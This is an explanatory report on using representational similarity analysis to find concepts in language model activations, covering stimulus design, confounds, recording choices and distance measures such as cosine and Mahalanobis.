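# Representational similarity analysis for locating concepts in language model activations

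## What representational similarity analysis measures

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) describes the information inside a system, such as a brain region or a neural network, through the similarities among its responses. A researcher presents a set of stimuli, records the system's internal response to each one, measures how similar each pair of responses is, and compares the resulting table with one that a hypothesis predicts. Neuroscientists introduced the method in 2008, and by 2019 researchers were applying it to language models. One use is to find the parts of a model that separate a concept from other concepts. For example, prompts asking for opposites might produce similar responses in some part of the model, whatever their language or layout, while prompts asking for plurals produce different ones. That part would then carry information about which task the prompt poses.

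### From a prompt to activations

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model first looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. A stack of layers then modifies the vector at each token position, one layer after another. This running vector is called the residual stream.

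Each layer contains two kinds of component. An attention head moves information between positions: for a given position it computes a weighted mixture of information from other positions and adds the result to the residual stream. In models that generate text from left to right, the mixture covers only the current position and earlier ones, so the last position of a prompt is the only one that can reflect the whole prompt. The other component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The MLP then adds the neurons' combined output to the stream. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, a study that used RSA to find concepts in attention heads, write the result of layer ℓ at the last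 token as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + MLP(ℓ) + a(ℓ,1) + a(ℓ,2) + … + a(ℓ,J)

where h is the residual stream and a(ℓ,j) is the output of the j-th of the layer's J heads. Because the layer only adds things up, a researcher can record each head's contribution before it merges with the rest. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta that several of these studies use, has 80 layers with 64 heads each, which gives 5,120 heads to examine one at a time.

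Here, an activation is the vector that part of the model produces for a given input at a given token position. A unit is any part that a researcher scores individually: a layer, an attention head, a neuron, or a learned feature (a pattern of activity that a separately trained network extracts from the activations).

### Activations as points in a space

Two numbers can specify a point on a sheet of paper, and three can specify a point in a room. Similarly, each layer of the base version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, produces 768 numbers per token, which specify a point in a 768-dimensional space. If we take one such list of numbers for each of a hundred prompts, we get a hundred points. The layer's representational geometry is how these points are arranged, meaning which ones are close together and which are far apart.

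Cosine similarity is the usual measure of closeness in work on language models. It compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors entry by entry, sums the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (6, 8), the sum is 50 and the lengths are 5 and 10, so the similarity is 1. The second vector is twice as long but points the same way. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the sum is 0, so the vectors are at right angles. Vectors that point in opposite directions have a similarity of −1. Subtracting the cosine from 1 turns it into a dissimilarity. Comparing a single neuron's activations requires another measure, such as the plain difference, because the neuron produces only one number at a time and the cosine of two non-zero single numbers can only be 1 or −1.

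### The three steps

Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, divide RSA into three steps. The researcher first estimates how dissimilar the responses to each pair of stimuli are and puts the values in a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), a square table with one row and one column per stimulus. Many studies of language models use the equivalent table of similarities instead. The researcher then compares that matrix with the one that a hypothesis predicts, usually by a correlation coefficient. The last step is to use statistical inference to assess how reliable the result is and whether one hypothesis fits better than another.

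A made-up example of the first two steps uses four prompts, which cover opposites in English, opposites in French, plurals in English and plurals in French. They form six pairs. If a unit encodes only the concept, the two pairs that share a concept should have a similarity of 1 and the other four a similarity of 0. The table of these predictions is the design matrix. Two attention heads might give the following cosine similarities.

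| Pair of prompts | Prediction | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites English, opposites French | 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Plurals English, plurals French | 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Opposites English, plurals English | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Opposites French, plurals French | 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Opposites English, plurals French | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Opposites French, plurals English | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

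Spearman's rank correlation replaces the values in each column with their ranks and correlates the ranks. For head A it is 0.83, the maximum that six distinct values can reach against this prediction. For head B it is exactly 0, because that head's similarities depend mostly on the language of the prompt.

Head B does carry some trace of the concept, though, which the correlation misses. Its same-concept pairs score 0.30 and 0.20, while the pairs that share neither concept nor language score 0.10 and 0.15. RSA compares whole geometries, so a property that accounts for a small part of a unit's activity gets a low score even if one could read it off the activations without error. *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language* (Chrupała and Alishahi, 2019) gives the example of sentence length, which may be easy to predict from a sentence's vector even though it has little effect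 on the similarities among the vectors. A low RSA score is therefore poor evidence that information is absent. To test whether a property can be predicted from the activations, researchers train a probe, which is a small classifier or regression, on them.

The tables in real studies are much larger. Opiełka and colleagues used 1,050 prompts, which make 550,725 distinct pairs for each head. This number overstates the amount of evidence, because every prompt appears in 1,049 of those pairs and the entries are therefore far from independent. Ordinary significance tests for correlations don't account for this dependence, so the third step has to.

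### Why neuroscience wanted such a method

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini proposed the method in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). Their field had three branches that were hard to relate quantitatively: measurements of brain activity, measurements of behaviour, and computational models. To test a model directly against a brain recording, a researcher has to know which unit of the model corresponds to which channel of the recording, and this is usually unknown. A channel may be a single cell or a voxel, the small block of tissue that functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) resolves. The same problem arises when comparing two kinds of scanner, two people or two species.

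An RDM avoids the problem because its rows and columns stand for stimuli. If a person and a model receive the same 50 pictures, both yield a 50-by-50 table, however many voxels or artificial neurons were measured, and researchers can compare the tables without matching voxels to neurons. The original paper compared fMRI responses to visual objects, in early visual cortex and the fusiform face area, which responds to faces, with computational models of widely varying complexity.

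The similarity matrix leaves out the roles of individual neurons. Rotating all of a head's output vectors together changes the numbers in them but leaves every cosine between them the same. A researcher can therefore use RSA to establish that a head separates opposites from plurals, but has to go back to the activations to find the direction in which they differ.

### Comparing two systems, or searching inside one

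In 2008, the purpose of representational similarity analysis was to compare systems. This report covers a second use, in which the researcher writes down a design matrix and compares a single system's matrix with it, repeating the comparison for every unit to find where the fit is best.

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, carried out both analyses on the same attention heads, in 17 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. The task was to complete abstract sequences that followed one of eight patterns, such as AAABAAA, where the missing eighth element is B. To compare the models with humans, they built one 8-by-8 RDM from human EEG recordings (electrical activity at the scalp) and another from each head's outputs, then correlated the two to obtain a "brain score". To search inside the model, they used 1,200 items that varied in pattern,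 alphabet (English words, German words or symbols) and response format. They correlated each head's similarities with a design matrix that marked pairs with the same pattern to obtain a concept score.

The two scores identify different heads. Their correlation across heads averaged only 0.10 over the 17 models, ranging from −0.20 to 0.33. It was positive in every Llama model and negative in every instruction-tuned Qwen model. A head whose geometry resembles human brain activity on a task may therefore encode the abstract pattern poorly, so similarity to brain activity cannot replace a concept score.

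Early studies of language models used the method in both ways. Chrupała and Alishahi (2019) correlated the similarities among sentence vectors with those among the sentences' grammatical parse trees. In a 24-layer BERT, the correlation peaked between layers 15 and 22, but untrained networks also showed some correlation under the more lenient measure of tree similarity. In *Blackbox meets blackbox*, Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues (2019) compared the layers of several language models with one another and with fMRI scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. They also varied how much preceding text each model received to find which layers integrate information across sentences.

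In *Picking BERT's Brain*, Lepori and McCoy (2020) compared hypotheses to test whether BERT's vector for the verb in a sentence like "The doctors by the cars are ugly" reflects the subject (doctors) more than the nearer noun (cars). They found that it did. The geometry correlated at 0.524 with the subject hypothesis, 0.478 with the nearer-noun hypothesis and 0.440 with a hypothesis using a random noun absent from the sentence. All three hypotheses included the verb itself and so shared much of their fit, which makes the differences between the correlations more informative than their absolute values.

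*Decoding In-Context Learning* (Yousefi, Betthauser and colleagues, 2023) applied RSA to Llama-2 70B and Vicuna 13B. Each prompt gave the model points on a straight line and asked for another point on it. The design matrix held 1 for each pair of prompts whose lines had the same slope and 0 for every other pair. As the prompts included more example points, the similarities between activations fit this matrix better in every layer examined except the first, and the models' numerical errors shrank. Yousefi and colleagues chose RSA partly because it has no parameters to train, whereas a probe can learn accidental patterns in its training data. *Causality ≠ Invariance* and its forerunner, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), applied the same kind of matrix to single attention heads.

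### Sensitivity, specificity and invariance

Saying that a model "represents" a concept in a particular unit makes several claims at once. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) use information theory to separate these claims. Let s be the concept that a prompt expresses, r the unit's activation, and n a nuisance attribute, meaning a property such as language or length that should not affect the result. The entropy H of a variable measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is. The mutual information I(s;r) is how much knowing r reduces the uncertainty about s.

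- Sensitivity is I(s;r) / H(s). It equals 1 if the activation reveals the concept without error.
- Specificity is I(s;r) / H(r). It equals 1 if nothing except the concept makes the activation vary.
- Invariance to n is 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s), where the bar means "given that s is already known". It equals 1 if, among prompts with the same concept, the activation carries no information about n.

(Medical testing uses the words sensitivity and specificity for the rates of true positives and true negatives, which are different quantities.)

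A unit can score perfectly on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, prompts might ask for opposites or plurals, in English or French, in short or long form, with all eight combinations equally common. Each attribute then has an entropy of 1 bit. A head with four possible states, one for each combination of concept and language, has a sensitivity of 1, because its state always reveals the concept. Its own entropy is 2 bits, so its specificity is 0.5, and its invariance to language is 0. A second head, with one state for each combination of concept and length, has the same sensitivity and specificity, but its invariance to language is 1. A perfect probe for the concept would succeed equally well on both heads, but only the second head's outputs stay the same when the prompt changes from English to French.

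An RDM captures some of these properties better than others. According to Pohl and colleagues, high dissimilarity between categories indicates sensitivity, and low dissimilarity within a category indicates invariance to whatever varies there. An RDM captures specificity less well in brain research, because experimenters usually average the responses to repeated presentations of a stimulus, which removes much of the unrelated variation before they compute the matrix. A language model produces the same activation each time it processes the same prompt, apart from rounding, so there is no such noise to average away, and any variation within a category must come from other properties of the text. If the researcher keeps every prompt as a separate row, that variation remains in the matrix and lowers the fit.

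Pohl and colleagues add a fourth dimension, functionality, which is whether later processing uses the information. Similarities among recorded activations cannot show this, because a unit may carry information that no later part of the model uses. Testing functionality requires an intervention, such as removing the unit and measuring how the output changes.

All of these measures also depend on which attributes the researcher varied. Pohl and colleagues illustrate this with a search for a brain response to the ripeness of apples. If the experiment uses a variety whose red apples are ripe and whose green ones are not, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. The researcher can distinguish the two only by using a variety that can be both green and ripe. The same problem can arise with prompts. If every request for an opposite is in English and every request for a plural is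 in French, a head that encodes only the language will match the concept's design matrix perfectly.

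## Choosing the stimuli and recording the activations

If every request for an opposite is in English and every request for a plural is in French, a unit that separates the two sets of prompts could be responding to either the task or the language. A better distance measure or a stricter statistical test won't show which, so the researcher has to rule out one explanation when choosing the prompts.

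### Near and distant contrasts

Separating the target category from a similar contrast category is better evidence about the concept than separating it from a very different one, because fewer other differences could explain the result. Suppose the target category consists of prompts that ask for opposites and the contrast category consists of weather reports. A head that responds to question-and-answer layout will separate the two, and so will a head that responds to short lines. If the researcher replaces the weather reports with prompts that ask for synonyms, using the same layout and the same kinds of words, these heads will produce much the same output for both categories. Only the relation between the words will still distinguish "hot, cold" from "big, large".

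For some concepts, a researcher has to choose between two near contrasts, the concept's opposite and a neutral case. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, compare "This film is wonderful" with "This film is awful", which expresses the opposite evaluation, and with "This film lasts two hours", which expresses none. A unit that responds only to the presence of an opinion will separate the first sentence from the third but not from the second. Models probably contain such units. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which of a model's learned features contribute to a sentiment probe. The most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases and was almost equally active on positive and negative prompts, so it seems to detect the kind of text rather than its polarity. If sentences about running times were the only contrast,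 a researcher could mistake it for a feature of positive sentiment.

Opposites cause a different problem when the concept is the whole scale rather than one end of it. If the concept is mood, a passage about despair expresses it as fully as a passage about joy. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), which presents a method for extracting concept directions, mostly uses negatives that are close in meaning but lack the concept, and keeps a pair only if several models agree on its label. For some concepts, however, the negatives come from the opposite end of the scale. A probe separates these pairs perfectly even though both sides express the concept, so its accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Language models also wrote the whole corpus, so the pairs may partly reflect how such models typically write a contrast.

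Including both kinds of contrast avoids having to choose between them. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues wrote 312 sentences on 24 topics for each of three concepts. Each sentiment or policy topic has two opposing formulations and two neutral ones. They fitted conceptors to the opinionated sentences and to equal numbers of neutral sentences on the same topics. A conceptor is a filter that keeps the directions in which a set of activations varies most. The directions from the opinionated sentences preserved the contrast better in all 40 combinations of model, concept and fitting method they compared, so shared topics can't account for the whole result.

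### Crossing the nuisance attributes

Even stimuli from closely related categories differ in ways the researcher didn't intend. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a study of steering models towards particular words, lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing among the common unintended differences between positive and negative prompts. In image models, the errors collected in *Probing the Probes* (2025) suggest that a classifier for buildings relies partly on the sky.

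The standard remedy is to cross the attributes, so that every concept appears equally often in every language, format and length. A prompt's format then gives no clue to its concept. Pinier and colleagues wrote 25 items for each of the 48 combinations of pattern, alphabet and response format. Both alphabet and format match in 16.1% of item pairs that share a pattern and 16.7% of pairs that don't. A head that responds only to alphabet and format therefore won't appear to encode the pattern when its similarities are compared with the pattern's design matrix.

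Research on evaluation awareness asks whether a model's activations distinguish tests from ordinary use. Earlier prompt sets took their tests from benchmarks with rigid templates and their ordinary requests from casual chat, so a unit that responds to templates would have appeared to detect tests. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) adds casual tests and template-style requests, crossing purpose and format in a two-by-two design. The cells still draw on different datasets (school-style benchmarks, logged user prompts and a set of dialogues), which may also differ in topic and vocabulary.

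Using a single prompt format would also have been misleading for function vectors, which sum the outputs of attention heads chosen for their causal effect on a task. Opiełka and colleagues found that these vectors reliably distinguish concepts within one format, but that the vectors for the same concept are nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. If every prompt had been open-ended, the function vectors would have looked like abstract representations of the concepts. The formats also differed in the number of solved examples, with five in the open-ended prompts and three in the multiple-choice prompts. This difference can't inflate the concept score, because the number of examples doesn't depend on the concept, but an apparent effect of format could be partly due to the number of examples.

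Crossing works only for attributes that can vary independently of the concept. In five of Pinier and colleagues' eight patterns, the symbol that appears once is also the correct answer. Some attention heads concentrate on this symbol, and people also concentrate their gaze on it. The correlation between the heads' attention and human gaze averaged 0.47 on those five patterns and 0.12 on the other three. We can't tell from the five patterns whether the symbol attracts attention because it is rare or because it is the answer. More alphabets wouldn't help, because the confound is part of the patterns.

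A crossed design also assumes that the model can do the task in every cell. The base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B completed open-ended sequences of English words correctly at least 90% of the time, but sequences of symbols only 18.5% to 33% of the time. A head may therefore fail to group the symbol prompts by pattern because the model never identified the pattern. The prompt format can cause such failures. In Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, adding the chat template used in training raised accuracy on multiple-choice symbol items from 33.5% to 80.5%.

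### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two prompts that differ only in the concept. For *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues built 350 pairs in each of four languages, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs. The prompts in each pair share a task, style, length and topic, and differ only in whether the wording suggests a test or a real request.

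Stimuli can rarely isolate a concept perfectly, as *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) acknowledges. For example, negation usually adds a word, so the negative sentence is also longer. Using several languages helps because English puts one word before the verb, while French puts "ne" and "pas" around it. Nguyen and colleagues also made models negate sentences in the other three languages by adding a direction computed from English pairs. A difference in length would hardly explain this result.

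Minimal pairs make RSA a stricter test. The two stimuli in a pair share almost all their words but differ in the concept, so a head that encodes words represents them as highly similar. The design matrix predicts low similarity between them.

### The same tokens in two roles

Li and Webb (2026) took this idea further in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by keeping all the words and changing only their order. They trained small transformers from scratch on sequences that list two entities, each followed by its attribute, and then repeat one of the entities. The correct output is that entity's attribute, so "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" should be followed by "tall". (The experiments used arbitrary tokens in new pairings each time.) One hypothesis is that the network attaches a different abstract identifier to each pair and finds the answer by matching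 identifiers. An attention head at the last position might then carry either the identifier of the queried pair or the queried entity itself.

To distinguish these possibilities, Li and Webb wrote each problem in two orders, equivalent to "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" and "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice". Both prompts contain the same five tokens, end in the same token and have the same answer. They differ in Alice's role, since she belongs to the first pair in one prompt and the second pair in the other. Writing a second problem, about Carol, in both orders brings the total to four prompts. The table shows what any two of them have in common.

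| | Alice, first pair | Carol, first pair | Alice, second pair | Carol, second pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice, first pair** | itself | role | token | – |
| **Carol, first pair** | role | itself | – | token |
| **Alice, second pair** | token | – | itself | role |
| **Carol, second pair** | – | token | role | itself |

If a head carries the role, every prompt about a first pair resembles all the others about a first pair, whoever they mention, and high similarities fill the upper-left and lower-right blocks. If a head carries the token, a prompt resembles only the reordered version of itself, and high similarities form a diagonal across each of the other two blocks. Li and Webb used 20 problems, which gave 40 prompts and 780 pairs of prompts. A pure role head would show high similarity in 380 of these pairs and a pure token head in 20.

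Li and Webb applied this test to heads they had already selected by their causal effect. The heads that retrieve the identifier, mainly two in the first layer, produced a strong two-block matrix. The heads that retrieve the attribute produced blocks with a visible diagonal, so they seem to carry both kinds of information. But the blocks could also reflect the entity's earlier position, because the first pair always occupied the first two positions in the prompt. The diagonal is equally ambiguous, because the two versions of a problem share their answer as well as their final token.

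An earlier experiment, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), separated a token's role from the answer. It gave Llama 3 70B triples of arbitrary tokens that followed one of two rules. The third token repeats the first under ABA and the second under ABB. Each set of tokens had four prompts, which combined each rule with each of two possible answers. Heads that track the abstract variable (A or B) produced blocks in the similarity matrix, while heads in later layers that retrieve the answer produced diagonal bands. Both patterns came from the same model and the same prompts, so the blocks were not just a by-product of the design.

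### Where in the prompt to record

Most of these studies record activations at the last token, since it can reflect the whole prompt. If all prompts end in the same word, such as "Answer:", differences in the final token can't drive the result. But Opiełka and colleagues' open-ended prompts end in "A:" and their multiple-choice prompts end in an opening bracket, so some of the difference between formats may come from the final token.

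The model also prepares its next word at the last position, so what a researcher finds there depends on the layer. Li and Webb trained probes at the last position on ABA prompts and tested them on ABB prompts, and vice versa. In the first five of the network's 12 layers, the probes identified a token's role perfectly under the new rule. From the eighth layer on, they identified the correct answer perfectly but couldn't identify the role at all. Labels can create the same ambiguity. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) uses activations from the last token before a model labels an argument, and groups the arguments by the model's label. This suits a study of the model's own judgement, but the next word also differs between the groups, so the grouping alone can't show whether the activations reflect the judgement or the model preparing to write the label.

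Recording at the word that expresses the concept avoids some of this, but grammar then affects what the activation can contain. Nguyen and colleagues recorded at the negated verb and at the final token of the sentence, usually the full stop. In English, "not" comes before the verb and can influence its activation. In French, the verb comes between "ne" and "pas", so in a model that reads from left to right, the verb's activation can't reflect "pas". In Chinese, the negator and the verb sometimes merge into one token, so the two sentences in a pair differ in the recorded token itself.

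The choice of token also matters for single words. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) takes the activation at the tokens of a word such as "Jupiter" and subtracts the average activation over 100 baseline words, which serve as the contrast category. An earlier approach used the last token of the prompt "Tell me about Jupiter", where the activation can also reflect the request and the upcoming reply.

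Averaging over all tokens, as Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues do, removes the need to guess where the concept appears, but it can dilute the concept's effect. If a concept shifts the activation of one token in 20 by 10 units and leaves the others unchanged, the average shifts by only half a unit. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) reports that many tokens labelled with a concept such as joy had activations in the normal range for unrelated tokens, and that a small subset accounted for most of the separation between the two groups.

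A single token position may not suit every unit. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the early heads that turn tokens into abstract variables had their effect at the third token of each solved example, while later heads acted at the last token of the prompt. A search that records only the last token can give a low score to a head that acts at an earlier token.

### Which vector to record

If layer 5 computes a concept and adds it to the residual stream, the concept may still be visible at layer 20, so a good fit there doesn't show that layer 20 computed the concept. Individual head outputs are easier to attribute, but a concept spread over many heads can be hard to see in any one of them.

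A head first produces a short vector, which a matrix called the output projection converts into a vector as long as the residual stream. Pinier and colleagues recorded the vector before this projection, while the layer equation in the previous section uses the vector after it. This choice can change the similarities between stimuli, because the projection may stretch some directions more than others. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If a projection doubles the first entry, they become (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 0.6. Recording before the projection can give weight to differences that the head computed but that hardly reach the rest of the model, while recording after it can hide them.

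Researchers also have to choose whether to record activations before normalisation, to study what the residual stream contains, or after it, to study what the next component receives. In most current models, this step divides the vector by its overall size and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The division leaves cosines unchanged, but the weights can alter them. Scaling each recorded vector to length 1 is a separate operation that discards its original length. If a head marks a concept by producing a longer vector in the same direction, neither the scaled vectors nor their cosines will show it. Scaling is useful when researchers average vectors, because it prevents a few prompts with strong responses from dominating the mean.

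### How many stimuli

A set of n stimuli has n(n − 1)/2 distinct pairs. Forty prompts give 780 pairs, and Pinier and colleagues' 1,200 items give 719,400. Doubling the number of stimuli roughly quadruples the number of pairs, but it doesn't quadruple the evidence, because many pairs share a stimulus.

Rewording the same item adds even less. Suppose a set has two concepts, ten items per concept and five wordings of each item. These 100 prompts form 4,950 pairs, of which 200 join two wordings of the same item. A head that distinguishes individual items but has no information about the concepts would have a similarity of 1 for those 200 pairs and 0 for the rest. Because all 200 pairs share a concept, the head would get a concept score of 0.21. With five items per concept and ten wordings of each, there are still 100 prompts, but the score rises to 0.32. Leaving same-item pairs out of the correlation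 removes this false gain.

New items should also differ in content from the old ones. Nguyen and colleagues used each verb or other predicate in only one of their extraction, evaluation and test sets. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues left out one topic or domain at a time and tested whether directions found in the others still captured the contrast in the omitted one.

Several framings are still necessary because a concept's measured direction depends on the framing. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that directions from two framings of one concept align far less than directions from two halves of the items within one framing. In research on evaluation awareness, the choice of framing determined whether the measured effect appeared to rise or fall with model size. Averaging over framings can correct for this dependence, but adding items in the same framing can't.

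### Controls to build in before recording

- Write down the claim and choose a contrast category that differs from the target only in what the claim mentions. For a concept with two poles, include the opposite pole and a neutral version of each topic.
- Have people check a sample of the labels, especially if a language model wrote the prompts.
- Cross the concept with language, format, length and number of solved examples, with equal numbers in every cell.
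- Prepare a design matrix for each nuisance attribute as well as for the concept.
- List the attributes that can't vary independently of the concept, and name them as alternative explanations.
- Where the concept is a role or relation, present the same tokens in both roles and vary the answer separately.
- Run every prompt through the model's tokeniser to find words that split or merge and prompts that end in different tokens. Pinier and colleagues kept only words that form a single token in the model under study.
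- Measure the model's accuracy in each cell.
- Give every item an identifier that all its rewordings share, and reserve some items and at least one framing for testing.
- Fix the token position, the vector and any normalisation for each type of unit. If several positions are plausible, record them all and report them all.

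## Cosine distance and its alternatives

After recording the activations, the researcher computes a single number for how different each pair of vectors is. Several formulas can do this, and they measure different kinds of difference. In many language models, even unrelated pieces of text have a cosine similarity above 0.9, because all the activations share a large common component.

### The formulas

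Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two activations u and v:

1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine distance ignores the lengths of the two vectors but depends on the position of the origin, because adding the same vector to both usually changes the angle between them.

Correlation distance is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between the entries of u and the entries of v. This equals the cosine distance after subtracting from each vector the average of its own entries, ū or v̄:

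1 − cos(u − ū, v − v̄)

The vectors (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) have a cosine distance of 0.05 but a correlation distance of 0, because correlation distance subtracts each vector's mean before comparing them. This subtraction removes only a constant that affects all entries of a vector equally. If every activation has one very large entry and thousands of small ones, correlation distance is hardly better than cosine distance.

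Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points with d entries each:

√[(u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)² + … + (u_d − v_d)²]

Adding the same vector to both activations leaves their Euclidean distance unchanged, but doubling both activations doubles it. Teaching slides from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit (2014) show that baseline shifts don't affect Euclidean distance, while changes of scale don't affect correlation distance. If the researcher first scales every vector to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so the pairs have the same order under both measures.

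Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much the activations vary in each direction:

√[(u − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u − v)]

Here Σ is a covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each dimension and the covariance of each pair of dimensions. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the measure as Euclidean distance after a linear recoding that whitens the noise, giving it the same variance in every direction. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, a difference of 2 counts as 0.2 where the standard deviation is 10 and as 4 where it is 0.5.

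The cross-validated Mahalanobis distance, or crossnobis distance, compares two categories by their centroids. A centroid is the average activation over all stimuli of one category. The researcher splits the stimuli into two halves, computes the difference between the centroids separately in each half (δ₁ and δ₂), and multiplies the two differences:

δ₁ᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ₂ / d

The result estimates a squared distance. *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016) divides by the number of dimensions to make regions of different sizes comparable. Leaving out Σ⁻¹ gives a cross-validated Euclidean distance.

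### A component that all activations share

Anisotropy is the tendency of activations to point in similar directions. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured it in three early language models as the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words from different contexts. In GPT-2, this average was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. A cosine similarity is therefore hard to interpret without this baseline. For example, an average similarity of 0.95 between uses of the same word is below the baseline if random words average 0.99. Ethayarajh subtracted the baseline from the similarities, which makes them easier to interpret but doesn't change the order of pairs within a layer.

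Subtracting the mean activation from each vector has a larger effect. Suppose that prompts for one concept produce the activation m + c and prompts for another produce m − c, where m and c are perpendicular and have lengths 10 and 1. The dot product is 100 − 1 = 99, and both vectors have a squared length of 101, so their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98, which makes the two concepts look almost identical. Their mean is m, and subtracting it leaves c and −c, whose cosine is −1.

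Subtracting the midpoint of any two different points makes them exact opposites, with a cosine of −1, even if they differ only by chance. That −1 is therefore not in itself evidence of a strong contrast. If k centroids have equal length after we subtract their mean, the average cosine between them must be −1/(k − 1). For the seven concepts in Opiełka and colleagues' study, that is −0.17, so unrelated concepts should have a slightly negative cosine.

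The size of the common component varies widely. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages the activations for each distinct token, then divides the distance of these averages from their common centre by the centre's distance from the origin. In GPT-2 this ratio is around 0.8 in the early and middle layers and 0.3 in the last, while in Gemma-2 it settles around 0.6 to 0.7. If the deviations from the centre are at right angles to it and to one another, two unrelated tokens have a cosine of 1/(1 + ratio²). This gives 0.61 for a ratio of 0.8, close to Ethayarajh's figure for GPT-2's middle layers, and 0.92 for a ratio of 0.3.

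Newer models can be more extreme. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) examined 21 base models from five families. In the layers where the models' languages overlapped most, the average cosine between random activations ranged from 0.86 to 0.99, with the highest values in Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B. By contrast, *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last tokens of different prompts and found averages of about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and about 0.8 in a Pythia model. The baseline can also change abruptly between layers. In the Llama models that *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) examined, the similarity of random words rose sharply in the second layer and then fell. A researcher comparing raw cosines across layers could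 mistake such a jump for a change in how the model encodes the concept.

### When ranking the similarities is enough

A large common component need not spoil a concept score. Opiełka and colleagues and Pinier and colleagues both compute cosines directly from the head outputs and then apply Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order of the similarities. If every activation consists of m plus a deviation, and all the deviations have length 1 and are at right angles to m, then

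raw cosine = (100 + centred cosine) / 101

for an m of length 10. All the raw cosines now fall between 0.98 and 1, but their order is the same as before, so the concept score is too. One of Holmström and colleagues' measures shows similar robustness. It counts how many languages appear among each token's nearest neighbours by cosine, and subtracting the mean changed it by only 0.003 on average across the 21 models.

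The order can change if the deviations differ in length. Suppose three activations have deviations (1, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1). The first two point the same way, with a cosine of 1, and the third is at right angles to both. Adding m as a third entry of 10 gives (1, 0, 10), (3, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10). The cosine is now 0.982 for the first two and 0.990 for the first and third, so the pair at right angles looks more similar than the pair that points the same way. With a large m, the raw cosine distance is approximately the squared Euclidean distance between the deviations divided by 2|m|². It therefore depends on response strength, which researchers usually choose cosine distance to exclude.

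Rounding can also disturb the order. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only about five values between 0.98 and 1. Computing the similarities in that format would turn most of the pairs in the example into ties, so it is safer to convert the activations to 32-bit numbers first.

### A few dominant dimensions

The cosine between vectors u and v is a sum with one term per dimension, uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|), so we can calculate each dimension's contribution. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this for 500,000 random pairs of tokens in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, one of the 768 dimensions contributed at least 99% of the average cosine.

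Such a dimension does little harm to rankings if its value is nearly the same for every token, because it then adds about the same amount to every similarity. To test whether such dimensions also determined which pairs were similar, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the largest contributors and correlated the new cosines with the old ones. In layer 11 of BERT, after one dimension was removed, the new cosines explained only 4.6% of the variance in the originals. In the last layer of GPT-2, the figure was 82% after removing one dimension and 23% after removing three. These dimensions responded especially to full stops and to the first position in the text. Setting the dominant ones to zero hardly changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, so the cosines mostly reflected dimensions that had little effect on the output.

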